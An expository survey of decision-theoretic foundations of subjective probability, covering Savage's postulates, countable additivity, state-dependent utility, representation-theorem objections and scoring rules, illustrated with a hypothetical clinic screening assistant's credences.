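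Savage's construction combines infinitely many steps, so it assumes that the union of any infinite sequence of events is also an event. Wakker (1981), in *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures*, proved that fineness and tightness suffice without this assumption. Gaifman and Liu later proved the same result with a different construction, which arranges the divisions in a tree. They also show that a countable collection of events can satisfy the postulate. An event in such a collection may have no part with exactly a third of its probability, but it has parts with probabilities as close to a third of its own as one likes.

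### Continuity and countable additivity

Villegas introduced monotone continuity, a condition on infinite sequences of events. Suppose each event in the sequence *A*₁, *A*₂, … contains the one before. Under this condition, if none of these events is more probable than *B*, then neither is their union. Equivalently, if every event in a shrinking sequence is at least as probable as *B*, then so is their intersection.

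Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, restates two of Villegas's results. They assume that unions of infinite sequences of events are also events. According to the first, if a probability agrees with a ranking, then the ranking satisfies monotone continuity exactly when the probability is countably additive. This means that the addition rule also holds for an infinite sequence of disjoint events:

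$$P\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} P(A_i)$$

If *P* is countably additive, the probabilities of a growing sequence of events approach the probability of their union. So if none of them exceeds *P*(*B*), the probability of the union can't exceed it either. An agent violates this condition if they give credence 0 to each ticket in a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. For every *n*, the agent considers "the winning number is at most *n*" no more probable than the impossible event. But the union of these events is the sure event, which the agent considers more probable than the impossible event.

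Villegas's second result is that if a ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms and monotone continuity and has no atoms, then exactly one probability agrees with it, and that probability is countably additive. An atom is an event of nonzero probability that the agent cannot split into two events of nonzero probability. Each sector of the wheel is an atom if the agent makes no distinctions within it.

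These assumptions can replace Savage's postulate because they imply tightness. Suppose *E* ≻ *F*. The part of *E* outside *F* has positive probability, and since it isn't an atom, we can split it and keep the less probable piece. Repeating this gives a shrinking sequence *G*₁, *G*₂, …, in which each event is at most half as probable as the one before. By continuity, the intersection of these events has probability zero. If every *F* ∪ *G*ₙ were at least as probable as *E*, continuity would imply that *F* is too, which contradicts *E* ≻ *F*. So some *F* ∪ *G*ₙ lies strictly between *F* and *E* in probability.

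Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that an agreeing probability exists or is unique. It holds trivially in a finite space, because a growing sequence of events must stop growing, so its union is one of its members. Infinitely many probabilities agree with the strict ranking of the three causes of the cough, and none agrees with the five-state ranking by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, though both rankings satisfy continuity. Richness, here the absence of atoms, adds comparisons fine enough to leave only one probability.

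Savage's postulate can hold without continuity. For example, an agent could face an infinite lottery combined with a perfectly divisible wheel, and rank events by a finitely additive probability that is uniform over the wheel and gives every ticket probability 0. If *E* is more probable than *F* by some margin, the agent can divide the wheel into cells with probabilities smaller than that margin, as the postulate requires. The ranking therefore has exactly one agreeing probability, which is not countably additive.

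### A ranking by length that breaks ties

Wakker describes a ranking that violates both conditions. Positions on the wheel run from 0 to 1, and the events are finite unions of intervals [*a*, *b*), which include *a* but not *b*. The agent considers the longer of two events more probable. If they have the same length, it considers the one with more of its length in the left half, [0, 1/2), more probable. It ranks them equally only if these amounts are also equal. One might describe this agent as believing that the left half is more probable than the right, but by less than any positive number.

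The ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms. Additivity holds because combining the same disjoint event with each of two others adds the same length to each, and the same amount to each in the left half.

The left half is strictly more probable than the right half, [1/2, 1), because of the tie-breaking rule. The events [0, 1/2 − 1/*n*) for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and so on are each shorter than the right half and so less probable. But their union is the left half, which is more probable, so the ordering violates monotone continuity.

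The ranking also violates Savage's postulate. If the agent divides the wheel into finitely many cells, at least one cell contains some length from the left half. Adding that cell to the right half produces an event longer than the left half, so the left half is no longer more probable. Fineness holds, because the agent can make the cells as short as it likes, but tightness fails.

We can show that no probability agrees with the ranking by dividing the wheel into *n* cells, each made of an interval of length 1/(2*n*) from the left half and a matching one from the right. These cells tie, so an agreeing probability would give each 1/*n*. If *n* is even, the agent ranks the left half above *n*/2 cells, which have the same total length but less of it on the left, and below *n*/2 + 1 cells, which are longer. The left half's probability therefore lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/*n* for every even *n*,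 so it must be 1/2. The right half must then also have probability 1/2, although the agent ranks it strictly lower.

This example shows that a common account of de Finetti's and Koopman's results is wrong. The agent can divide the wheel into any number of equally probable cells, as they assumed, but there is still no agreeing probability. Wakker concludes that they constructed only an almost agreeing probability, which in this case is length. Liu's claim that such partitions are enough for a numerical representation needs the same correction.

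| Ranking | Monotone continuity | Savage's postulate | Agreeing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes of a cough, no ties | holds | fails | infinitely many |
| Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's five states | holds | fails | none |
| Length, with ties broken by the left half | fails | fails | none |
| Infinite lottery and a divisible wheel | fails | holds | one, not countably additive |
| Length alone | holds | holds | one, countably additive |

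### Weaker conditions

Many ordinary problems contain atoms, such as "no rain tomorrow", which may have a large probability and no parts that the agent distinguishes. Earlier axioms for rankings with atoms either used a cancellation condition like Scott's or allowed only finitely many atoms, all equally probable. Mackenzie proposes two alternatives that avoid both restrictions. Together with monotone continuity, each guarantees that exactly one countably additive probability agrees with the ranking.

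The first, "unlikely atoms", requires an event that contains no atoms and is at least as probable as its complement. Suppose "no rain" has probability 0.4 and the agent can divide the possible amounts of rain as finely as it likes. Then "some rain" meets the requirement.

The second, "third-order atom-swarming", can hold even if all the probability is in atoms. For each atom, there must be a collection of disjoint, less probable events that the agent can sort into three groups, each at least as probable as the atom. Suppose a clinic counts how many patients it sees up to the first case of flu, and each patient independently has flu with probability 1/5. The possible counts have probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. For a count of one, the three groups can be {2, 8}, {3, 5} and {4, 6, 7}, with probabilities of about 0.202, 0.210 and 0.220. The same pattern works for every later count,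 because each probability is four-fifths of the one before. No finite space can satisfy this condition, because no event with positive probability is less probable than the least probable atom.

Uniqueness does not depend on nonnegativity. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie, 2025) considers an agent who ranks events by how much a clue supports them, so that some events rank below the impossible event. If the ranking satisfies Villegas's conditions other than nonnegativity, exactly one normalised signed measure (an additive function that can take negative values) represents it.

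Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing* (1976) enlarges the set of comparisons instead of the set of events. The agent compares sums of events as well as single events. In the notation of Scott's condition, the sum **1**_A + **1**_B counts how many of A and B occur, and the agent ranks such sums by their expected value. For example, a travel agent might judge whether more people in a group will go to Hawaii or to Acapulco, without assigning a probability to any single trip.

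De Finetti's axioms of order, nontriviality and nonnegativity carry over from events to sums. Adding the same sum to both sides of a comparison must preserve it, whether or not the events overlap. The last axiom excludes infinitely small differences: if *X* ≻ *Y*, then for any sums *Z* and *W* there is a number *n* for which *nX* + *Z* ≽ *nY* + *W*. Suppes and Zanotti prove, for both finite and infinite spaces, that a ranking of events has an agreeing probability exactly when it can be extended to a ranking of sums that satisfies these axioms. Their proof uses the theory of measuring lengths by laying copies of a rod end to end, with the sure event as the unit.

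The word "unique" in Suppes and Zanotti's title applies to the extended ranking. The two probabilities given earlier for the causes of the cough, which put pneumonia at 0.20 and 0.27, agree on every comparison of events but extend to different rankings of sums. Four copies of "pneumonia" have an expected value of 0.8 under the first and 1.08 under the second, so only the second ranks them above one copy of the sure event. The agent has to make comparisons like this one before the probability is unique. If the interviewer elicits them by offering a choice between four tickets on pneumonia and one on the sure event, the agent must also value four prizes four times as much as one. Suppes and Zanotti avoid this requirement by treating the comparisons as judgements of belief, not value.

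### The dispute over countable additivity

De Finetti rejected countable additivity as a requirement on beliefs, and Savage preferred not to assume it. De Finetti's main objection was that no countably additive probability can treat all the tickets alike in an infinite lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The probabilities would sum to 0 if each ticket had probability 0, and to infinity if each had the same positive probability. A finitely additive probability can give each ticket 0, the set of even-numbered tickets 1/2, and the set of multiples of any *m* 1/*m*. As Liu interprets him, de Finetti wanted agents to be free to hold any distribution, including this one.

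The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach reply that any real process of choosing a whole number would favour the small ones. Liu illustrates this with a prime number that would fill about 6,685 printed pages. It is hard to imagine a procedure that, before anyone had discovered this number, would have been as likely to select it as 1,729.

Ernest Adams gave a stronger argument by showing that failures of countable additivity can expose an agent to a sure loss. In a version that Liu presents, the agent gives ticket *n* a credence of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These credences sum to only 1/2, although the agent is certain that some ticket will win. For each ticket, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ whatever happens but costs 3/4 if that ticket wins. Each bet has a positive expected value of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ × 1/4. But if the agent accepts them all, it receives 1/2 in total and pays 3/4 on the winning ticket,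 so it is certain to lose 1/4.

Defenders of finite additivity answer that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Liu considers this a double standard, because the theory already idealises agents as knowing every logical consequence of what they believe. But infinite betting can also guarantee a loss for an agent with countably additive credences. On a perfectly divisible wheel, each exact position has credence 0, so the agent would consider it fair to give away a ticket on every position, and one of those tickets must win. Anyone who uses Adams's argument must therefore explain why an agent should accept an infinite list of favourable bets but not one fair bet for each position on a wheel.

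Pawitan and Lee do not think the dispute is serious. They cite Jon Williamson's (1999) proof, which derives countable additivity from betting by assuming that only a finite amount of money is involved. The dispute matters even less for eliciting credences, because an interviewer can ask only finitely many questions, and if the answers fit a finitely additive probability, they also fit a countably additive one. Villegas also proved that any fine and tight ranking can be extended to one that satisfies monotone continuity, so assuming continuity loses no generality.

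### Adding a randomising device

Violating additivity may be irrational, but an agent can violate richness rationally, for example by having opinions about only three causes of a cough. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* accepts this and treats Savage's postulate as a structural axiom. If credences consist in preferences, an agent with too few events has no precise credences. The agent may already have them if credences exist independently of preferences, and additional events then only let someone else find out what they are. This second view fits separate elicitation better, since the aim there is to measure beliefs the agent already has. But if the assistant has never compared pneumonia with sectors of a wheel, it may form an opinion only when someone asks, and some of the precision would then come from the elicitation rather than from its earlier beliefs.

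In practice, an external device such as a fair spinner can supply the missing events. The agent's own opinions can then be arbitrarily coarse, provided it can compare events with the spinner's outcomes. A decision may need very few of these comparisons. For example, treating the patient is better when the credence in pneumonia is above 1/9, so the interviewer can ask whether pneumonia is more probable than the spinner landing on a given sector of a wheel with nine equal sectors. If the assistant says yes, it should treat the patient.

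This method assumes that the agent considers the sectors equally probable, which may be false even if the manufacturer made them equal. The interviewer can check by asking whether the agent minds moving a prize from one sector to another. Even if the assistant's credences in the sectors of a 100-sector wheel only range from 0.009 to 0.011, an event that it considers as probable as 20 sectors could have a credence anywhere from 0.18 to 0.22. The count works even if the patient's illness and the spin aren't independent, but finding credences in combinations such as "pneumonia and sector 3" requires either independence or further questions.

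The agent must also judge the spinner and the illness by the same standard. Mackenzie notes that Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work revealed systematic violations of additivity when only some events have stated probabilities. The agent might prefer a ticket on one half of the spinner to a ticket on "a cold", and a ticket on the other half to a ticket on "not a cold". If it considers the two halves equally probable, no probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires the probability of a cold to be below 1/2 and the second requires it to be above 1/2.

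When the interviewer uses tickets to elicit the comparisons, the prize must also have the same value to the agent in both events. If 100 dollars is worth more to the assistant when the patient has pneumonia, it may choose the pneumonia ticket even though it considers the sector more probable. Adding sectors to the wheel would make the measurement more precise, but it would still mix probability with value.

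## Why can choices alone not separate belief from utility?

Savage's theorem derives a probability and a utility from a single ranking of acts. Like the ticket method, it assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Savage's axioms do not guarantee this, because they rule out only some of the ways a prize's value can vary from state to state.

### Bets in Savage's theorem

Savage defined "more probable" in terms of bets. Suppose the agent prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*. A bet on an event *A* yields *x* if *A* occurs and *y* if it doesn't. If the agent prefers the bet on *A* to a bet on *B* with the same two outcomes, then by Savage's definition it considers *A* more probable than *B*. If getting *x* instead of *y* is an equally large improvement in every state, the bets differ only in how likely they are to yield *x*.

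Savage assumed that the agent can rank all acts, that it isn't indifferent among all outcomes, and, in his sixth postulate, that it can divide events finely. Three more postulates connect bets with beliefs:

- **The sure-thing principle (P2).** If two acts yield the same outcomes as each other outside an event *E*, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those outcomes are.
- **State-independent ranking of outcomes (P3).** If the agent prefers *x* to *y*, then it also prefers an act that yields *x* on an event *E* to one that yields *y* there and is otherwise the same. The exception is a null event, one for which the agent never cares what an act yields.
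- **Independence of the event ranking from the prize (P4).** If the agent prefers a bet on *A* to a bet on *B* for one pair of better and worse outcomes, it does so for every such pair.

*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* divides Savage's proof into three steps. Savage defines a ranking of events from preferences among bets, shows that exactly one probability agrees with that ranking, and then derives a utility.

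The postulates ensure that the ranking of events satisfies de Finetti's axioms. For additivity, suppose *C* shares no state with *A* or *B*. A bet on *A* ∪ *C* and a bet on *B* ∪ *C* both yield *x* on *C*. By the sure-thing principle, the agent's preference between them stays the same if both yield *y* there instead, which turns them into bets on *A* and *B*. For nonnegativity, a bet on *A* differs from a bet on the impossible event only by yielding *x* rather than *y* on *A*. By P3, the agent therefore prefers the bet on *A*, or is indifferent if *A* is null.

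The sixth postulate makes the probability unique. Savage then showed that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give each outcome the same probability. Each act therefore works like a lottery with stated chances, so he could derive the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. By the resulting theorem, expected utility represents the agent's preferences, with a unique probability and a utility that is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

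Ramsey reversed the last two steps, deriving the utilities first and then using them to measure credences. This can fix a probability that the ranking of events does not determine. For example, the assistant's strict ranking of the three causes of the cough allows any credence in pneumonia between 0 and 1/3, but the value it places on a bet on pneumonia could fix that credence at 0.27.

### Lotteries as prizes

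Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler version of Savage's theorem in 1963. In their version, an act yields a lottery with stated chances in each state. One could then measure the assistant's credence that the patient is ill by offering it a choice between a prize it receives only if the patient is ill and a ticket with a stated chance of winning the same prize whatever the patient's condition. If the assistant is indifferent when the chance is 0.2, its credence is 0.2. The stated chances supply the fine gradations, so two states are enough.

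Their proof shows where the probability comes from. Anscombe and Aumann apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to acts, and mix two acts by mixing the lotteries that they yield in each state. With finitely many states, these axioms imply that the agent ranks acts by a sum

$$V(f) = \sum_s U_s(f(s))$$

where *U*ₛ gives the expected utility of the lottery that *f* yields in state *s*. Each state has its own utility function, and there are no credences yet.

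They next assume that the agent ranks lotteries in the same way in every state that isn't null. The utility functions for these states then agree on every standard gamble, so each is a positive affine transformation of a single utility *u*:

$$U_s = a_s u + b_s$$

The constants *b*ₛ add the same total to every act, so they never affect a choice. Dividing each *a*ₛ by their sum gives positive numbers that sum to 1, and Anscombe and Aumann take these as the probabilities:

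$$P(s) = \frac{a_s}{\sum_t a_t}$$

The number *a*ₛ measures how much the agent gains from a better outcome in state *s* rather than a worse one, and it is 0 when *s* is null. It could be large because the agent considers *s* probable, or because the agent cares more about what happens in *s*. Treating *a*ₛ as a measure of probability alone assumes that the agent cares equally about outcomes in every state.

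### The rescaling identity

A state-dependent utility gives the same outcome different values in different states. Allowing such utilities makes it easy to produce new representations from an old one. Choose a positive number *k*(*s*) for each state so that the products *k*(*s*)*P*(*s*) sum to 1. Multiply the probability of each state by *k*(*s*) and divide all the utilities in that state by *k*(*s*):

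$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s \big[k(s)P(s)\big]\,\frac{u(f(s))}{k(s)}$$

The factors cancel in every term, so every act keeps its expected utility and the agent's preferences stay the same. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that this rescaling can turn any probability that gives every state a positive value into any other such probability. Setting *k*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*)/*P*(*s*) turns *P* into *Q*.

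In the clinic example, let *k* be 2.5 if the patient is ill and 0.625 if the patient is healthy. The assistant's credences of 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.5, and the losses change as follows:

| Pair | State | Credence | Correct care | Needless treatment | Missed illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ill | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| First | healthy | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Second | ill | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
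| Second | healthy | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 12.8 |

Under the second pair, treating has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6, the same as under the first pair. The two pairs also give the same expected losses for the acts that nobody could carry out. For example, an act that results in a missed illness in both states has an expected loss of 8 under the first pair and 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 12.8 = 8 under the second.

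The two pairs describe assistants that would make the same choices among the nine acts, despite having very different beliefs and utilities. One thinks the patient is probably healthy and considers a given outcome equally bad whether the patient is healthy or ill. The other thinks illness and health are equally likely, and considers the same outcome four times as bad when the patient is healthy.

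The difference matters to someone who wants the assistant's opinion but has different values. A patient who assigns a loss of 5 to needless treatment should wait if the credence in illness is 0.2. If the credence is 0.5, the patient should accept treatment, because treating has an expected loss of 2.5 and waiting has an expected loss of 4.

Watching how the assistant responds to evidence doesn't separate the two pairs either. Suppose a test is positive for 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. After a positive result, the first pair gives a credence in illness of about 0.69 and the second gives 0.9. But every expected loss under the second pair is now 0.52 times the corresponding loss under the first, so the same acts still minimize expected loss under both. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, make the general point that two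 representations can lead to different updated probabilities but the same updated preferences.

Ramsey's search for an event with credence one half has the same problem. Baccelli notes that the agent's credence in such an event could be 1/3 if the original utilities are multiplied by 3/2 when the event occurs and by 3/4 when it doesn't. Both 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 equal 1/2, so the agent still doesn't mind whether the better prize comes when the event occurs or when it doesn't. Baccelli adds that Ramsey's requirement that the agent not care about the event itself helps only by assuming that each prize is worth the same whether or not the event occurs, and the agent's choices cannot verify that.

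Even a null event may have positive probability. An agent who cares about nothing that happens after its own death would be indifferent among all prizes delivered then. Savage's theorem would assign probability 0 to the agent's death, although the agent may consider it quite likely.

### Which currency is constant?

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the "unique" probability can depend on which currency an observer treats as constant in value. In Baccelli's version of their example, two currencies trade one for one in some states and one for two in the others. For example, suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if a central bank cuts interest rates and two dollars if it doesn't. The agent can exchange money freely and values it in proportion to its amount.

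The agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the bank cuts rates and one that pays 100 dollars if it doesn't. An observer who treats the dollar's value as constant therefore infers that the agent gives the cut a probability of 1/2. Another observer offers the same tickets in euros. 100 euros are worth 100 dollars if the bank cuts rates and 200 dollars if it doesn't, so the agent values the ticket that pays if there is no cut twice as much as the other. If this observer treats the euro's value as constant, they infer a probability of 1/3 for the cut.

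If the agent can also bet on a finely divided wheel, its preferences satisfy Savage's postulates in either currency, and each observer derives exactly one probability. Both observers expect the agent to make the same choices, because each can convert the other's tickets into their own currency. Their probabilities differ because one treats 100 dollars as the same outcome in every state, while the other treats 100 euros that way. The agent may value neither currency equally in both states, for example if prices also depend on the bank's decision.

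### What the axioms exclude

Savage's postulates exclude some state-dependent utilities. Karni and Schmeidler describe someone who prefers carrying an umbrella on a walk if it rains and not carrying one if it's sunny. These preferences violate P3, because the ranking of the two outcomes reverses from one state to the other.

They also give an example that satisfies P3 but violates P4. A person buying life insurance always prefers more money, but is more averse to risk over money paid after their death. Their utility for *x* dollars is *x* while they are alive and √*x* after they die. They can bet on an event of probability 1/20 in which they are alive or an event of probability 1/3 in which they have died. For a prize of 100 dollars, the first bet has an expected utility of 100/20 = 5 and the second 10/3, so they choose the first. For 25 dollars, the expected utilities are 1.25 and 5/3, so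 they choose the second. The size of the prize changes which event appears more probable, which P4 forbids.

The clinic's second pair passes both tests. Dividing all the losses in a state by the same number keeps them in the same order, as P3 requires. It also preserves the ratios between differences in losses, so changing the size of the prize never reverses a preference between bets. The postulates therefore require utilities to have the same shape in every state, but they allow the same difference between outcomes to matter more in one state than in another.

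A further axiom about the same acts couldn't exclude one pair and keep the other, because both pairs produce the same ranking of acts, and any condition on preferences is either true or false of that ranking. The economist Edi Karni concluded, in a passage that Baccelli quotes, that the probability is unique only by a convention that utility is state-independent, which the axioms do not imply.

A defender of Savage could reply that the outcomes are underdescribed. If a missed illness is worse in one state than in another, it should count as two outcomes. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* assumes that outcomes contain everything the agent cares about. But outcomes described this finely may be possible only in certain states. For example, "100 dollars when it buys 50 euros" cannot occur in a state where the two currencies trade at par. Finer descriptions make it more plausible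 that an outcome has the same value in every state, but P3 and P4 compare the same outcome across states, so the agent must then have preferences about many more impossible acts.

Karni and Schmeidler divide the states into finitely many cells, such as "alive" and "dead", and keep the assumption only within each cell, so they apply P4 only to events in the same cell. Choices then determine the probabilities within each cell, but the total probabilities of the cells can be any positive numbers that sum to 1. For example, an insurer could infer how probable the person thinks a fire is if they are alive, but not how probable they think their own death is. Even inferring the probability of the fire requires assuming that utility doesn't vary within the cell.

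Some economic results require a particular probability, so Karni and Schmeidler also propose a convention for choosing one. They scale the utilities so that one more dollar at the agent's current wealth is worth the same in every state. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of two states, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much in the first. The convention gives the first state a probability of 2/3. An asset that gains 2 dollars in the first state and loses 3 in the second then has an expected return of −0.50 dollars under the agent's credences and about +0.33 under the conventional probabilities. A risk-averse agent would buy a small amount of it, because the expected utility gain per unit from the first state (1/2 × 2 × 2) exceeds the expected loss from the second (1/2 × 1 × 3).

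Under the conventional probabilities, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow holds again, so a risk-averse investor buys some of a risky asset exactly when its expected return exceeds that of a safe one. But Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that these probabilities may not represent the agent's beliefs and can change with the agent's wealth. This may not matter for predicting investments, but someone who wants the agent's opinion gets a number that also reflects how much the agent needs money.

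### Derivations without expected utility

The rescaling identity uses the expected-utility formula, so one might hope to avoid it with a derivation that does not assume expected utility. Such a derivation would also apply to more people. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* describes an experiment that offered a choice between these two lotteries:

| | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
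| First lottery | 5% | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Second lottery | 10% | 0% | 5% | 85% |

Most subjects chose the second, although for any amount, the first is at least as likely to pay that much or more. No one who prefers more money to less and maximises expected utility would do this, but the subjects presumably still have credences. The paper adds that advice to maximise expected utility would be pointless if we could measure people's credences only if they already followed it.

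Its own theorem therefore restricts only preferences among bets with two prizes. The agent's preferences among these bets must rank all events, and the ranking must not depend on the prizes. A bet must be no better than receiving the good prize for certain and no worse than receiving the bad prize for certain. The preference between two bets must also stay the same if both are changed to pay the good prize on a further event, disjoint from the events on which they already pay it. With Savage's condition that events are finely divisible, these axioms determine exactly one probability. The agent need not have a utility function, and may be unable to compare, say, careers as a doctor and as a rock star.

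The theorem's derivation of probability also needs prizes whose value does not vary with the state. The clinic's second pair, with a fair wheel added to supply finely divided events, shows why. The credence in illness is 0.5, the good prize is correct care, and the bad prize is a missed illness. Replacing the bad prize with the good one in the ill state reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6, and doing so in the healthy state reduces it by 0.5 × 12.8 = 6.4. The second reduction is four times the first for every pair of prizes, so the ranking of events doesn't depend on the prizes, and all the axioms hold. The theorem then gives illness a probability of 0.2, not 0.5. It does exclude the person buying life insurance, because their ranking of events depends on the size of the prize.

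Chew and Sagi (2005), in *Event Exchangeability*, start from swaps instead of bets. Two disjoint events are exchangeable if the agent never minds swapping the outcomes that an act yields on them. One event is at least as probable as another disjoint event if it contains a part that is exchangeable with that other event. Their three axioms have these effects:

- Of any two disjoint events, one must contain a part that is exchangeable with the other.
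- If two disjoint events are exchangeable, adding a third event that isn't null to one of them makes it too large to be exchangeable with any part of the other.
- An infinite sequence of disjoint events, each exchangeable with the next, can contain only null events.

Exchangeability alone would not be enough, because two events can each be exchangeable with a third but not with each other. Chew and Sagi give an example in which *A* and *C* are each exchangeable with *B*, but the agent's interest in the prize on *A* depends on how the prizes within *B* are divided. Under some divisions, the agent would rather have the better prize on *A* than on *C*. The axioms exclude such cases and determine exactly one probability. They do not require expected utility, continuity, P3 or P4. For example, they allow an agent who ranks acts by average payoff and breaks ties by choosing lower variance.

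But an agent's willingness to swap prizes also depends on both belief and value. In the currency example, the agent is willing to swap dollar prizes between "the bank cuts rates" and "it doesn't", but not euro prizes. If the agent can also bet on a finely divided wheel, the three axioms hold in either currency and give the cut a probability of 1/2 in dollars and 1/3 in euros. Chew and Sagi describe their first axiom as natural for finely divisible events only "in the absence of state dependence", and the currency example shows why that qualification matters. Their theorem makes weaker assumptions about how the agent treats risk, but it does not determine which prizes have a constant value.

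The decision theorist Robert Nau has argued that every theory of choice under uncertainty that takes payoffs as given has this problem. Baccelli disagrees and argues that models that depart from expected utility are less exposed to it. To see how a departure could help, suppose an agent evaluates bets on whether an event occurs by giving a weight of 0.4 to the outcome it values more and 0.6 to the other. If money is worth the same in both states and both outcomes are 10 dollars, adding a dollar to either outcome raises the bet's value by 0.4, and removing a dollar from either lowers it by 0.6. If a dollar were worth twice as much when the event occurs, the weights would instead switch when the bet paid 5 dollars if the event occurs and 10 dollars if it doesn't. The point at which the weights switch therefore shows which payoffs the agent values equally across states.

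This clue depends on knowing that the agent's weights switch exactly when its utilities are equal. It also disappears when the agent gives both outcomes the same weight regardless of which is better, as expected utility requires here. So choices can reveal something about state-dependence only if the agent departs from expected utility in a known way. Other approaches add data to the choices, for example by letting the agent influence which state occurs.

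### Other belief functions and decision rules

Rescaling changes the probability and the utility but keeps the expected-utility rule, while Zynda's objection changes the rule too. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), he argues that unless we simply assume expected utility, preferences that fit a probability also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability. Savage's theorem would then show that we can describe an agent as having probabilistic credences, but not that it has them.

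*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends Zynda's example to five alternatives. All of them reproduce the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser. Here they are for the assistant:

| Numbers for belief | Ill | Healthy | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability *P* | 0.2 | 0.8 | expected utility |
| 10*P* | 2 | 8 | expected utility |
| 9*P* + 1 | 2.8 | 8.2 | subtract 1 from each number, then weight |
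| 10 to the power *P* | 1.58 | 6.31 | raise each number to the power of the utility, then multiply |
| a different probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | rank-dependent utility |
| a different probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | expected utility, with state-dependent losses |

With losses in place of utilities, lower scores are better. In the fourth row, treating then scores about 6.31 and waiting scores 1.58⁸, or about 40. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 0.8 and 1.6, the original expected losses.

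The fifth row uses a theory that adds an attitude to risk. In rank-dependent utility, a risk function converts the probability of getting the better outcome into the weight the agent gives it. Suppose this agent gives the better outcome a weight of 0.2 when its probability is 0.4, and 0.8 when it is 0.6. Treating yields its better outcome if the patient is ill, so its loss is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Waiting yields its better outcome if the patient is healthy, so its loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. An agent with credence 0.4 in illness could therefore make the same choices as one with credence 0.2.

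This alternative is more limited when events are finely divisible. No other probability then orders the events in the same way, so a belief function paired with a different risk function has to violate additivity. For instance, it could take the square root of every probability, which the risk function could then square. State-dependent utilities don't have to preserve even the order, so a representation that uses them could treat illness as more probable than health.

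In what he called a "flat-footed" reply to Zynda, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that a non-additive measure isn't a probability function, so it doesn't fit the usual definition of probabilism, which says that rational credences obey the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* objects that credences are not themselves numerical functions. On its reading, probabilism says that some probability function can accurately represent a rational agent's credences, which doesn't rule out that 9*P* + 1 can represent them too. Hájek's reply works only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on someone's beliefs. Most people don't assume this about utilities, which they compare to temperatures that can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

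The paper defends a view it calls structural realism, on which the first four rows of the table describe the same beliefs in different ways, but the last two describe different beliefs. This agrees with Elliott's answer to Zynda, and it works well for Zynda's example. Multiplying by 9 and adding 1 doesn't attribute any new attitude to the assistant, and anyone can recover 0.2 from 2.8 by reversing the calculation. But one of the last two rows attributes an attitude to risk, and the other attributes a greater concern about healthy patients. If the assistant has one of these attitudes, its credence really is 0.4 or 0.5, and someone relying on its opinion would need to know that.

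Another reply, which philosophers call constructivism, is that preferences are all there is to belief. All six rows then represent the same facts, and choosing the first is a convention. This removes the question of which row is correct, but it means that the assistant's 0.2 is not an opinion that the patient could combine with different values. Meacham and Weisberg reject a foundational role for representation theorems. They argue that we can't use the theorems to explain what degrees of belief are, or to justify the norms that credences should obey the laws of probability and that people should maximise expected utility.

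*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* suggests treating the agent's comparative confidence as separate from its preferences. Savage's definition of "more probable" then becomes a claim that can be false, namely that the agent prefers to have the better prize on the event in which it is more confident. If the assistant judges illness and health equally probable but prefers a prize on health, either it reported its confidence wrongly or the prize isn't worth the same to it in both states.

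## Can credences be elicited when the utilities are unknown?

A patient who wants the screening assistant's opinion needs only its credence that the patient is ill, and would rather not measure its losses too. Economists who consult experts or run experiments often have the same problem, so they have devised payment schemes meant to reward honest reports whatever the agent's utilities are. These schemes can remove the effect of risk aversion, but not the effect of a prize whose value to the agent depends on whether the event occurs.

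### Betting quotients and quadratic scores

De Finetti used both bets and scores to turn a credence into an observable number. The betting quotient is the price at which the agent would either buy or sell a ticket, divided by the prize. The assistant's price of 20 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars in the event of illness gives a quotient of 0.2.

A score needs no opponent. The assistant reports a number *q* and receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the patient is ill and 1 − *q*² if the patient is healthy. If its credence in illness is *p*, its expected payment is

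$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the assistant's credence is 0.2, it expects 0.84 from reporting 0.2, 0.83 from reporting 0.3 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5.

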